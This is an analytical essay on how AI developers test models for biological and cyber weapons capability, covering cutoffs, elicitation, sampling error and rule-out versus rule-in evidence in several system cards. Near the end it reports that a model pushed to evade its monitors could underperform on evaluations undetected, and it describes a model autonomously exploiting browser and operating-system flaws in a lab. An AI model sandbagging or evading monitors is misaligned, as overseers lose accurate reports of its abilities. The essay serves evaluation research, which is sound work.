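The format of the answers also affects what a test measures. Ho and Berg reported in June 2025 that models had largely reached the top of the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. Over a year later, the much stronger GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% when it wrote its own answers to questions adapted from the same set. Recognising the right fix in a list is probably much easier than thinking of it, which an attacker would have to do. Strict marking may also explain part of the difference, since a scientist at the 80th percentile of OpenAI's expert group scored only 54%.

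SecureBio made a second version of its virology test with fewer shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. This suggests that its high score does not come mainly from the shortcuts SecureBio removed, which makes the score better evidence that the model can solve laboratory problems.

It is less clear how much laboratory work consists of problems like these. Much everyday work involves failed experiments, blurry images and conflicting observations. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, tests built from charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss this ambiguity. OpenAI's new test therefore consists of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. It wasn't designed to measure danger, but a novice weapon-maker would also need to interpret messy results.

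Even perfect troubleshooting advice may not be enough for an amateur to make a biological weapon. Skeptics argue that amateurs would also need physical skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and Ho and Berg find that the tests barely cover either obstacle.

Ho and Berg think these objections have some force but are not decisive. Expert virologists do not seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. If so, advice could make a real difference to some of them. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they could not rule it out, and they largely supported Anthropic's decision to turn on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Their position seems right to me on the evidence, because the tests had left out the main reasons for doubt. Good scores therefore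 could not remove those doubts, but nobody could point to a failed test as reassurance either.

This problem persists even with better models. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a data scientist with about 15 years of experience in and around biodefence, examines what biosecurity tests measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. That risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm, what they can already do, which materials they can get and how well the safeguards work. A proxy task measures none of these, so a model's score could double without the risk doubling.

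### Proxies as early warnings

Proxies can still help a developer decide when to start worrying. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every new model, and Ho and Berg note that they are the only type of test whose results people can easily compare over time and between companies. In mid-2025, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A developer can treat a sudden rise in scores as a sign that it is time to pay for a slower, more realistic trial.

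Such a warning can justify extra safeguards, though it would be a much weaker reason to halt training. OpenAI accepts that its High rating may be wrong and that laboratory trials with people could change it, but it keeps the safeguards in place in the meantime.

A proxy can also give a rough warning without closely resembling the real task. As long as new models get better at nearly everything, a higher score on any difficult biology test suggests that more dangerous abilities have improved too. But this pattern is unreliable. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on virology and got worse at molecular biology, so an evaluator who looked at only one of these tests would have been wrong about the other.

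A test should also be easier than the task it stands for, so that a model does well on it before becoming dangerous. OpenAI makes this argument for its SHP2 test, in which the model receives about half of the measurements and predicts the rest. This is much narrower than designing something new, so a model that struggles with it is probably not ready for the harder problem. The argument is good for a model working by itself, but weaker for an expert team with a laboratory, which could test many of the model's suggestions and keep the few that worked.

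The team might also want help with something other than design. At an OpenAI workshop, 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped the company identify five obstacles for experts: creative ideas, design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. All four Critical tests in the September card concern design. Sequitur's simulation covers automation, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would cause concern.

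## Setting the cutoff and drawing out the model's full ability

Without a cutoff, a test such as Sequitur's simulation can show that a model is better than its predecessor, but evaluators can't tell whether the improvement calls for safeguards. They should settle both the meaning of the threshold and the cutoff before they see the score. They also have to get the model to do as well as it can.

### Where cutoffs come from

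Many cutoffs are based on expert performance. The reasoning is that a novice who can consult a model that performs as well as a virologist in effect has a virologist on call. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the cutoff for the Virology Capabilities Test at 22.1%, the virologists' average. OpenAI used 31% for the same test in September 2026, so a model that scored 25% would meet Anthropic's cutoff but not OpenAI's.

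Evaluators can also divide a task into stages and require a model to complete a certain share of them. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 two long virology tasks that required it to plan how to acquire a pathogen and write the laboratory protocols. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as good evidence that the model was below the threshold, a score above 80% as good evidence that it had crossed it, and anything in between as a reason for more testing. However, a percentage doesn't show which stages the model failed, and some matter far more than others.

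If the tasks vary in difficulty, evaluators can look for where the model starts to fail. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* plots the success rate at each level of difficulty and finds where the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 95% of the easy tasks, 60% of the medium ones, 15% of the hard ones and 2% of the very hard ones. By the 10% standard it can do hard tasks, but by a 50% standard it can do only medium ones. The lower standard makes sense for a hacker who can try again after each failure, but less so when a failed attempt wastes months or alerts the police.

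A more principled method starts from the amount of risk that people would tolerate. In the earlier hypothetical case of 20 attempts in a decade, a 1% chance of success gives 0.2 expected successes. If society would accept at most 0.1 more expected successes, the chance could rise to 1.5%, and the cutoff belongs at the test score that corresponds to this rise. Anthropic did something similar for its 2025 trial with people, using its threat analysis to set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times the score of the group without the model. It is hard to know which test score corresponds to which risk, and Anthropic admitted that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift.

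The easiest cutoff to set is the score of an earlier model that the developer has already judged safe. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes this method as mainly for models behind the frontier, which only have to score consistently lower than the earlier model. It works less well for a developer's best model, because small gains can add up. If each new model scores 4 points more than the last on a test with an 8-point margin of error, every comparison looks like no change, but the score rises 20 points over five releases. Anthropic called this a "frog-boiling effect" and gave little weight to a test that had only an earlier model's score as its reference.

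Experts can also judge a model without a numerical cutoff. Anthropic asked the biosecurity specialists who questioned Claude Opus 4 whether releasing it without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. By the time of its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had its experts rate each model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Such a scale makes judgments easier to compare, but experts can still disagree widely. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

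### The cutoffs for Claude Opus 4

The 2025 card is a useful historical example because Anthropic published many of its cutoffs, though it kept some sensitive ones secret. The table covers the biology tests that a model could take without human participants. Experts marked the weapons questions by hand.

| Test | Stated cutoff | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% (best of five attempts) |
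| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% (at least one success in five attempts) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the cutoff |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading DNA synthesis screening | Complete, workable designs for at least one pathogen that evade several screening methods | No complete design |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
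| Creative biology | No clear cutoff; a score like Claude Sonnet 3.7's 41% is weak evidence of safety | 45% |
| Short computational biology tasks | Lower and upper bounds chosen with outside partners | Clearly below the lower bound on four of six |

The results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 scored above the upper cutoff on one virology task and in the middle zone on the other. It also beat the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On the weapons questions, it scored far below the cutoff and slightly below Sonnet 3.7.

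For creative biology, the interpretation of the result depended more on the choice of cutoff than on the score. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to get about 10%. If Anthropic had used expert performance as the cutoff, as it did for the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4's 45% would have been more than four times the cutoff. Compared with Sonnet 3.7's score, it was mildly reassuring.

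A developer with eight tests also needs a rule for combining their results. Suppose each test wrongly signals danger for 5% of safe models, and the errors are independent. If one signal is enough to fail a model, about a third of safe models will fail. If all eight tests must signal danger, and each detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, the developer will miss such a model more than half the time.

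Irregular bases the rule on the threat model. Each route to harm requires certain abilities, and a model poses the risk if it has all the abilities for any one route. This is better than counting alarms if the evaluators have thought of the right routes. Anthropic weighed the results together and turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

### Cutoffs in current system cards

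The Mythos 5.1 card lists "benchmarks of notable capability" where the 2025 card had thresholds. Reaching one is remarkable, but doesn't by itself mean that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A score of 80% on the long virology tasks, formerly a threshold, is now one of these benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on those tasks, and 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic concluded that these results, along with its other evidence, support the view that the model may have crossed CB-1.

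The DNA screening test has a much more demanding cutoff in 2026 than it had in 2025, when success with one pathogen could be enough to reach it. A model now has to meet all five of the test's criteria for all ten pathogens before Anthropic records even "low concern". Mythos 5.1 met them for one pathogen. Anthropic has a decent reason to distrust the test, since the automatic grading may accept designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would, and the company plans to retire it. But someone who read only that Mythos 5.1 stayed below the cutoff would not know how much the cutoff had been raised.

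Automated tests influence the conclusion even less for novel weapons. Mythos 5.1 exceeded a benchmark on both tests relevant to CB-2, but Anthropic calls such tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relied mainly on the exercises with people.

The same pattern continued with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In a 16-hour planning exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks how much higher the estimate would have had to be to change that conclusion. This is a fair complaint, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether even 30 days would have been enough.

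### How much a small test can show

Even with a well-chosen cutoff, a small test can mislead by chance. A model that fails all of 20 independent tasks may be incapable of such tasks, or it may have been unlucky. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all 20 is (1 − p)^20, which is about 36% for a true rate of 5%.

Statisticians usually report a 95% upper bound, which here is the success rate at which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A model that failed all 20 attempts could therefore still succeed about one time in seven. An attacker who made five independent attempts at that rate would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

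| Independent tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so evaluators must double the number of tasks to halve it. To show that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 tasks with no successes. That is a lot of work if experts have to write and check every task.

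Related tasks give less information than these figures suggest. Suppose the 20 tasks are five laboratory problems in four versions each. If a model that fails one version always fails the other three, the test has only five independent tasks and the upper bound is 45%. If the versions are only partly alike, the bound is between 14% and 45%. Irregular recommends running each task several times because models perform inconsistently. Repeated runs show how reliably the model fails those 20 tasks, but reveal much less about how it would do on others.

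A small test can be enough when the score is far from the cutoff. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the experts on 17 of 33 weapons questions. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 35% to 68%, well below the cutoff of 82%. Inconsistent marking adds some error, and Anthropic considered the marking unreliable, but the marking would have to be very bad to close that gap. But Mythos 5.1 scored 81% on a virology task with a benchmark of 80%, and another set of attempts could easily have scored below the benchmark.

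Changing a test's software can shift scores by about as much as chance does. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences between the two models meaningful. With 322 questions, a score in this range has a margin of error of about 5 points.

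More tasks help set an upper bound on a model's abilities only if they are hard enough for the model to fail. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound. The model solved some of them that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR could not set an upper bound from the results and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so.

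### Leaving a safety margin

Evaluators can allow for measurement error by setting the cutoff below the score at which they think a model becomes dangerous. The gap should also cover any progress models make before the next test. Suppose they put the dangerous score at 80%, the measured score could be 6 points too low, models gain about 3 points a month, and the next test is four months away. The cutoff should then be 80 − 6 − 12 = 62%. However, a harmless model that scores 65% will trigger an investigation or safeguards that it doesn't need.

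Anthropic gave up its fixed margin in 2024, but Google DeepMind still builds one into its alert thresholds, which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress becomes too fast for this "safety buffer", Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. In the example above, if models started to gain 6 points a month, evaluators would have to lower the cutoff to 50% or test every two months.

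The interval between assessments can be hard to predict. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to outsiders. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is substantially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for its safety. The buffer therefore has to last until the next assessment, however long that takes, and cover improvements too small to trigger one.

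A model that reaches an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the critical level. Google disclosed in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Changing it is sensible when the test turned out to be easier than the real task, but a developer could also raise the threshold every time a model reached it, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because the figures are not public.

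Google's tracked levels, which sit below its critical levels, can provide another warning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A margin for sampling error helps little if the model could have done far better under different conditions. The first step in elicitation is usually to prevent refusals. Anthropic does this by testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

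Testing a helpful-only version doesn't always bring out the best performance. On one of the 2025 virology tasks, the finished Claude Opus 4 did better than the helpful-only versions. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects that the weaknesses its experts noticed were somewhat worse in that version than in the finished model. This made Anthropic slightly less confident in placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. A developer can reduce this problem by testing several versions and using the highest score on each test.

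Evaluators also improve the prompts and tools. Anthropic's staff studied Claude Opus 4's failures and rewrote their prompts to address them. They gave the model time to reason and, for many tests, search tools or biology software. They left both kinds of tools out of the LAB-Bench run, where the model fell short of human level only at interpreting figures. The tools would probably have helped little with figures, but they could matter a lot on a test of research skills.

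A score can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. Claude Opus 4's 45% on creative biology was an average. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question, the score rose to 81%. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was right. That seems correct for these questions, but a hacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, so the best attempt matters more than the average when testing for hacking ability.

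Scores from repeated attempts can also look more impressive than they are. Claude Opus 4's 72% on the second virology task was its rate of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the attempts were independent and every part of the task was equally hard, its success rate on a single attempt would be only about 22%. Evaluators can use either figure, but they have to set the cutoff for the same number of attempts.

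A developer's staff may have a few weeks to draw out a model's full ability, while its users have months to find better prompts and build better tools. Anyone who stole the weights could also train the model further. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than it does, and it tries to test the kinds of systems that people are likely to build with a model. A model may also underperform on purpose, a possibility that Google covers in its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon's weapons risks.

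A low score from a single plain prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The evidence is much stronger if evaluators have tried better prompts, more tools and larger budgets, and the score has stopped rising.

### The dispute over the RNA task

Reviewers outside Anthropic doubted that it had done enough of this for Mythos 5.1. They were concerned about a task from Dyno Therapeutics in which the model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment, but isn't told what the experiment measured. It has to predict the numbers for other sequences and then design new sequences that would score as high as possible.

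Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, so Anthropic could base its benchmarks on their results. A model reaches the first benchmark if its average score is above the 75th percentile of these people, and the second if it is above the best person's score. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts and reached the first benchmark for both prediction and design. In prediction, it also exceeded the 90th percentile, and one attempt beat the best person's score.

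The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They noted that a million tokens cost $50, while specialists of this kind earn about $150 to $250 an hour. On those figures alone, two to three hours of a specialist's time would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The reviewers don't explain how they arrived at their lower range.

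Cost is a rough way to compare a person with a model, because a model can do some kinds of work much faster and more cheaply. But the reviewers' main point doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Models often do better on hard tasks with a larger token budget, and no model had reached the top of this test. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or explain why a million tokens was enough.

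Another version of the task gives their concern some support. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, along with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, and it improved on every measure. This doesn't show that the extra time and tokens caused the improvement, because the model could also learn from the reports. Anthropic would have to test each change separately to find out.

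A larger budget might have lifted Mythos 5.1 above the second benchmark, but it probably would not have changed the CB-2 conclusion, which rested on the experts' judgment. The reviewers thought the model was probably below CB-2.

Giving people and models equal resources would show whether the model can match a specialist in an afternoon, but not how useful it is to an attacker. The team described in CB-2 has millions of dollars and could spend far more than $50 on tokens. To estimate what such a team could achieve, evaluators need to keep increasing the budget until the score levels off.

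## Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

Once a model has reached a cutoff or stayed below it, evaluators have to decide what the result is evidence of. That depends on the test's two error rates, which are how often models over the threshold stay below the cutoff and how often models under the threshold reach it.

A rule-out evaluation has a cutoff that nearly every model over the threshold reaches, though many harmless models may reach it too. On a rule-in evaluation, hardly any harmless model reaches the cutoff, but many dangerous models may stay below it.

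### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 20% of models like the one under test are over the threshold. On a rule-out evaluation, 95% of those models reach the cutoff, and so do 60% of the models under the threshold. Among 1,000 such models, the results would look like this:

| | Over the threshold | Under the threshold | Chance of being over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cutoff | 190 | 480 | 190 of 670, or 28% |
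| Stay below the cutoff | 10 | 320 | 10 of 330, or 3% |

A low score reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 3%. A high score raises it only to 28%, because most models that reach the cutoff are harmless.

Suppose evaluators also have a rule-in evaluation, which 40% of models over the threshold and only 2% of the others can complete. A model that completes it has an 83% chance of being over the threshold. A model that fails still has a 13% chance, not far below the 20% evaluators started with.

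A model can also reach the cutoff on the rule-out evaluation and then fail the rule-in evaluation. If the two tests' errors are independent, the model's chance of being over the threshold is then 19.5%, almost the same as before either test, even though one of the tests was probably expensive.

The chance that a low-scoring model is over the threshold also depends on the share of models over it to begin with. If that share were half, a low score on the same rule-out evaluation would leave an 11% chance that the model is over the threshold, instead of 3%. A low score on an unchanged test therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve.

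Nobody knows the true error rates of these evaluations, because evaluators have no models that they know to be over a weapons threshold. Doctors can measure how often a test misses a disease because they eventually find out which patients had it. Evaluators have to argue for figures like 95% and 60% from the threat model and the design of the tasks.

### Why Claude Opus 4 got stronger safeguards

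In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's policy at the time required these for models over CBRN-3, the old threshold for known weapons. They included AI classifiers that screen requests and answers for weapons content, and tighter security for the model's weights.

Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold, and its policy didn't require that conclusion for the stronger safeguards to apply. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, they applied if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. A developer under such a rule needs good rule-out evaluations, because it can avoid the safeguards only with a convincing low result. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out evaluations. The company described rule-in evaluations as much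 harder to run, since they typically involve trials with people.

Even Anthropic's two-day planning trial could do little more than rule the ability out. The group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as much as the comparison group, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. But each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the ratio would have exceeded the limit if the comparison group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule the threshold out.

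No result in this trial could have ruled the capability in. Anthropic's marker of significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, which was mathematically impossible here. Its alternative marker was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would have required a score of 105% if it means a gain of 80 percentage points.

The other evidence suggested higher risk but was inconclusive. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers told the company Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company was not "claiming affirmatively" that it knew the model was risky, but that the model was close enough to the threshold to justify caution.

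After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections, even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the protections working before it needed them, and to start improving them. Low scores might therefore not have changed what Anthropic did in May 2025, although it reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

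Anthropic did rule out CBRN-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, above the 50% cutoff for ruling the ability out. Anthropic noted that both scores were below its 80% rule-in cutoff, but many dangerous models could also score below 80%. Better evidence came from biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7, and from the planning trial, where its ratio was only 1.70, though that figure came from an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable, but it depended on weighing the evidence together and not on any one rule-out evaluation.

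### How OpenAI ruled in a Critical capability

OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August 2026 looked much like Anthropic's about Opus 4. After a few days of preliminary evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability. It tightened security and paused some work on the model. But 25 days later it announced that Astra had met the threshold, a step Anthropic never took for Opus 4.

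The perfect score on ExploitBench would not have justified that step. The test contains 41 published flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and a model gets full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and successfully exploited that one. That success was evidence of recall as much as of skill.

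OpenAI's own version of the test used 20 flaws that became public after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra took full control of the engine much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks, so a test designed to measure whether Astra could exploit known flaws also produced direct evidence that it could find and exploit unknown ones.

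The most important evidence came from long attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they weren't allowed to contribute ideas or steer its research.

Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took less than 12 hours to gain full control of an operating system with extra defences switched on. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers.

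### How well the evidence fits the wording

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's evidence mostly concerns the one about zero-day exploits. The table compares each phrase of that condition with what OpenAI and the security company Irregular found. Irregular tested Astra separately on FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on current software and hardware with no planted flaws.

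| Phrase | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Astra found unknown flaws and built working attacks on them | Shown directly |
| "of all severity levels" | Results ranged from altering text messages on a phone to taking over a computer through its browser | Shown for a wide range |
| "many" | One browser and one operating system in OpenAI's long tests, plus databases, phones and browsers in Irregular's | Inferred from a small number |
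| "hardened" | Success against the official browser release and a hardened operating system, but none against Irregular's fully hardened targets | Shown for two targets |
| "real-world critical systems" | Widely used software, attacked in a laboratory | Partly inferred |
| "without human intervention" | Experts contributed no ideas, but did redirect Astra to the official browser release | Very nearly shown |

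The evidence is weakest for "many." OpenAI describes two successes against hardened targets. If those were the only two attempts, and OpenAI had picked the targets at random from the world's hardened systems, the 95% lower bound on Astra's success rate would be about 22%, since 0.22² is roughly 0.05. A fifth of those systems would certainly be many. But OpenAI didn't claim to have picked the targets at random, and it mentions "several" such evaluations while describing only two, so it may have left out some failures.

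Irregular's results are less favourable to OpenAI's conclusion. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category, Elite. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the test where Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that stops such an attack from spreading to the rest of the computer. Astra would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox.

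The two sets of results are compatible. There were only seven Elite challenges, and a model that fails seven independent tasks could still have a true success rate of up to 35%. OpenAI's attack on the browser escaped the sandbox after dozens of agents had worked on it for more than a day. The failures in Irregular's tests are therefore weak evidence against OpenAI's conclusion, though they do suggest that Astra could not break into every target.

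There is less evidence for the alternative condition, which requires new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets. Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 long attack scenarios from Irregular, with an average success rate of 59%. That shows it could carry out a whole attack, but not that its strategies were new. On tests of avoiding detection, it succeeded 52% of the time, about the same as its predecessor.

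OpenAI's summary of the threshold is looser than the framework's text. OpenAI wrote that Astra could attack "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", but the framework requires the targets to be critical systems and allows no human intervention at any step. The summary may just be simplified for a general audience, but an auditor would have to use the framework's stricter wording. That wording may change, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

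OpenAI's conclusion still seems right. Astra directly demonstrated the central capability the threshold describes, against the kind of target it describes, so nobody had to infer the capability from a question-and-answer test. The remaining dispute is about how many such systems Astra could attack.

### Why biology allows no such demonstration

OpenAI could let Astra attack a real browser because a copy of a browser is the same as the original. The copy can run on an isolated machine, a computer can check whether the attack worked, and the maintainers can fix the flaws before anyone else uses them. The exercise took about two days. It needed no novices, because the threshold concerns what the model can do by itself.

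Evaluators have no harmless substitute for a pandemic pathogen that would prove a model could help make the real one, and confirming that a new pathogen spreads between people would endanger them. The High threshold for biology also concerns help for novices, so the result of a test depends on the novices taking part as well as the model.

The same system card shows the effect of this difference. In biology, OpenAI ruled out the Critical level because Astra scored low on the four design tests. It set three of the cutoffs using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for one of them, and called this method preliminary.

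Those low scores can rule out the Critical level only if nearly every model that could help an expert create a new pathogen would reach the cutoffs. OpenAI claims only that low performance on the SHP2 test "may indicate limited Critical capabilities", which is a weaker basis for a decision than two successful attacks on real software.

### Low scores and lower bounds

OpenAI also acknowledges that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) goes further and argues that evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have found the right way to draw out a model's abilities. A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, but when a model fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have drawn it out.

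Their best example is a test of exploiting a common type of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, initially succeeded on 5% of the tasks. When other researchers gave the model better tools and a better procedure, it succeeded on 71% on the first attempt and on all of them with repeated attempts. A developer with a 50% cutoff would have wrongly ruled the capability out based on the original score.

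In the worked example, poor elicitation would reduce the share of dangerous models that reach the cutoff. If that share fell from 95% to 70% and nothing else changed, the chance that a model scoring below the cutoff is over the threshold would rise from 3% to 16%.

A rule-out evaluation can still be useful even though somebody might always find a better method, because a developer worried about misuse only needs to know what attackers could get out of the model, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could establish this in principle, if they are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. As long as nobody steals the weights, evaluators have some advantages, such as versions of the model that don't refuse and the option of further training.

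Those advantages are probably enough against amateurs but may not be enough against a government. Unfortunately, the method works best for thresholds about helping novices, and current models now reach most of the cutoffs on those tests. Developers therefore rely on rule-out evidence mainly for thresholds about expert teams, which have the skill and money to get more out of a model than its evaluators did.

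The argument is even stronger for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that its evaluators never discovered. It might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being caught. That doesn't show that it does so unprompted, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators who face this problem should either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. A higher bound is safer, but it means evaluators can rule out capabilities less often.

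### The zone of ambiguity

Many models now score too high for a rule-out evaluation to clear them, but no rule-in evaluation has shown that they are dangerous. Anthropic (2026) called this the "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February. Its models had reached the cutoffs on most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests also weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial as well, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

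The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* predicted something like this in August 2024. It argued that models might match experts on all the existing tests by 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify costly action. It proposed that developers start from a test that would convince nearly everyone and work backwards. Its example was a trial in which non-experts, each given $50,000 and perhaps three months, would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish.

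This would be a proper rule-in evaluation, though, as the essay acknowledges, people could still disagree about whether a 5% success rate among participants would be alarming or whether it would take 50%. Also, if most people in the comparison group succeeded without the model, the trial would reveal a serious danger without showing that the model added to it.

Anthropic has since reached a similar zone at CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without its safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These judgments are compatible because a model can greatly help a team without being able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, which is what CB-2 requires. A model below CB-2 can therefore still be quite dangerous.

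For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty", and it released the related model Claude Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it was already using. Few new automated tests were available to reduce that uncertainty. As far as MCNAIR could tell, the most recent one for CB-2 was the RNA task, which Anthropic introduced in May.

### Precaution and its price

Developers have mostly responded to this uncertainty by applying the safeguards anyway. Doing so is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, L is the loss from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, and C is the loss from applying them unnecessarily. This is equivalent to p being greater than C / (C + L).

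If the loss is 19 times the cost, a developer should apply safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. In the worked example, the developer would apply them to the model with mixed results, which has a 19.5% chance of being dangerous, but not to the one that stayed below the rule-out cutoff, which has a 3% chance. For a catastrophic weapon, the loss is presumably far more than 19 times the cost of a filter, so even 3% would be too high.

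Anthropic's experience suggests that the burden was tolerable. It expected its classifiers for Opus 4 to need only moderately more computing power and to block some legitimate requests by mistake. In 2026 it reported that it could introduce the ASL-3 protections on its own at a reasonable cost. More drastic measures would need stronger evidence. If the response did as much harm as would be expected from doing nothing about a dangerous model, the chance of danger would have to be above 50% to justify it, and being unable to rule the danger out would not be enough.

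Safeguards adopted as a precaution also give outsiders only weak evidence of danger. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Outsiders see the same safeguards whether the company thinks the chance of danger is 10% or 90%, so a rival can reasonably reply that Anthropic chose to be careful and never showed that there was a danger.

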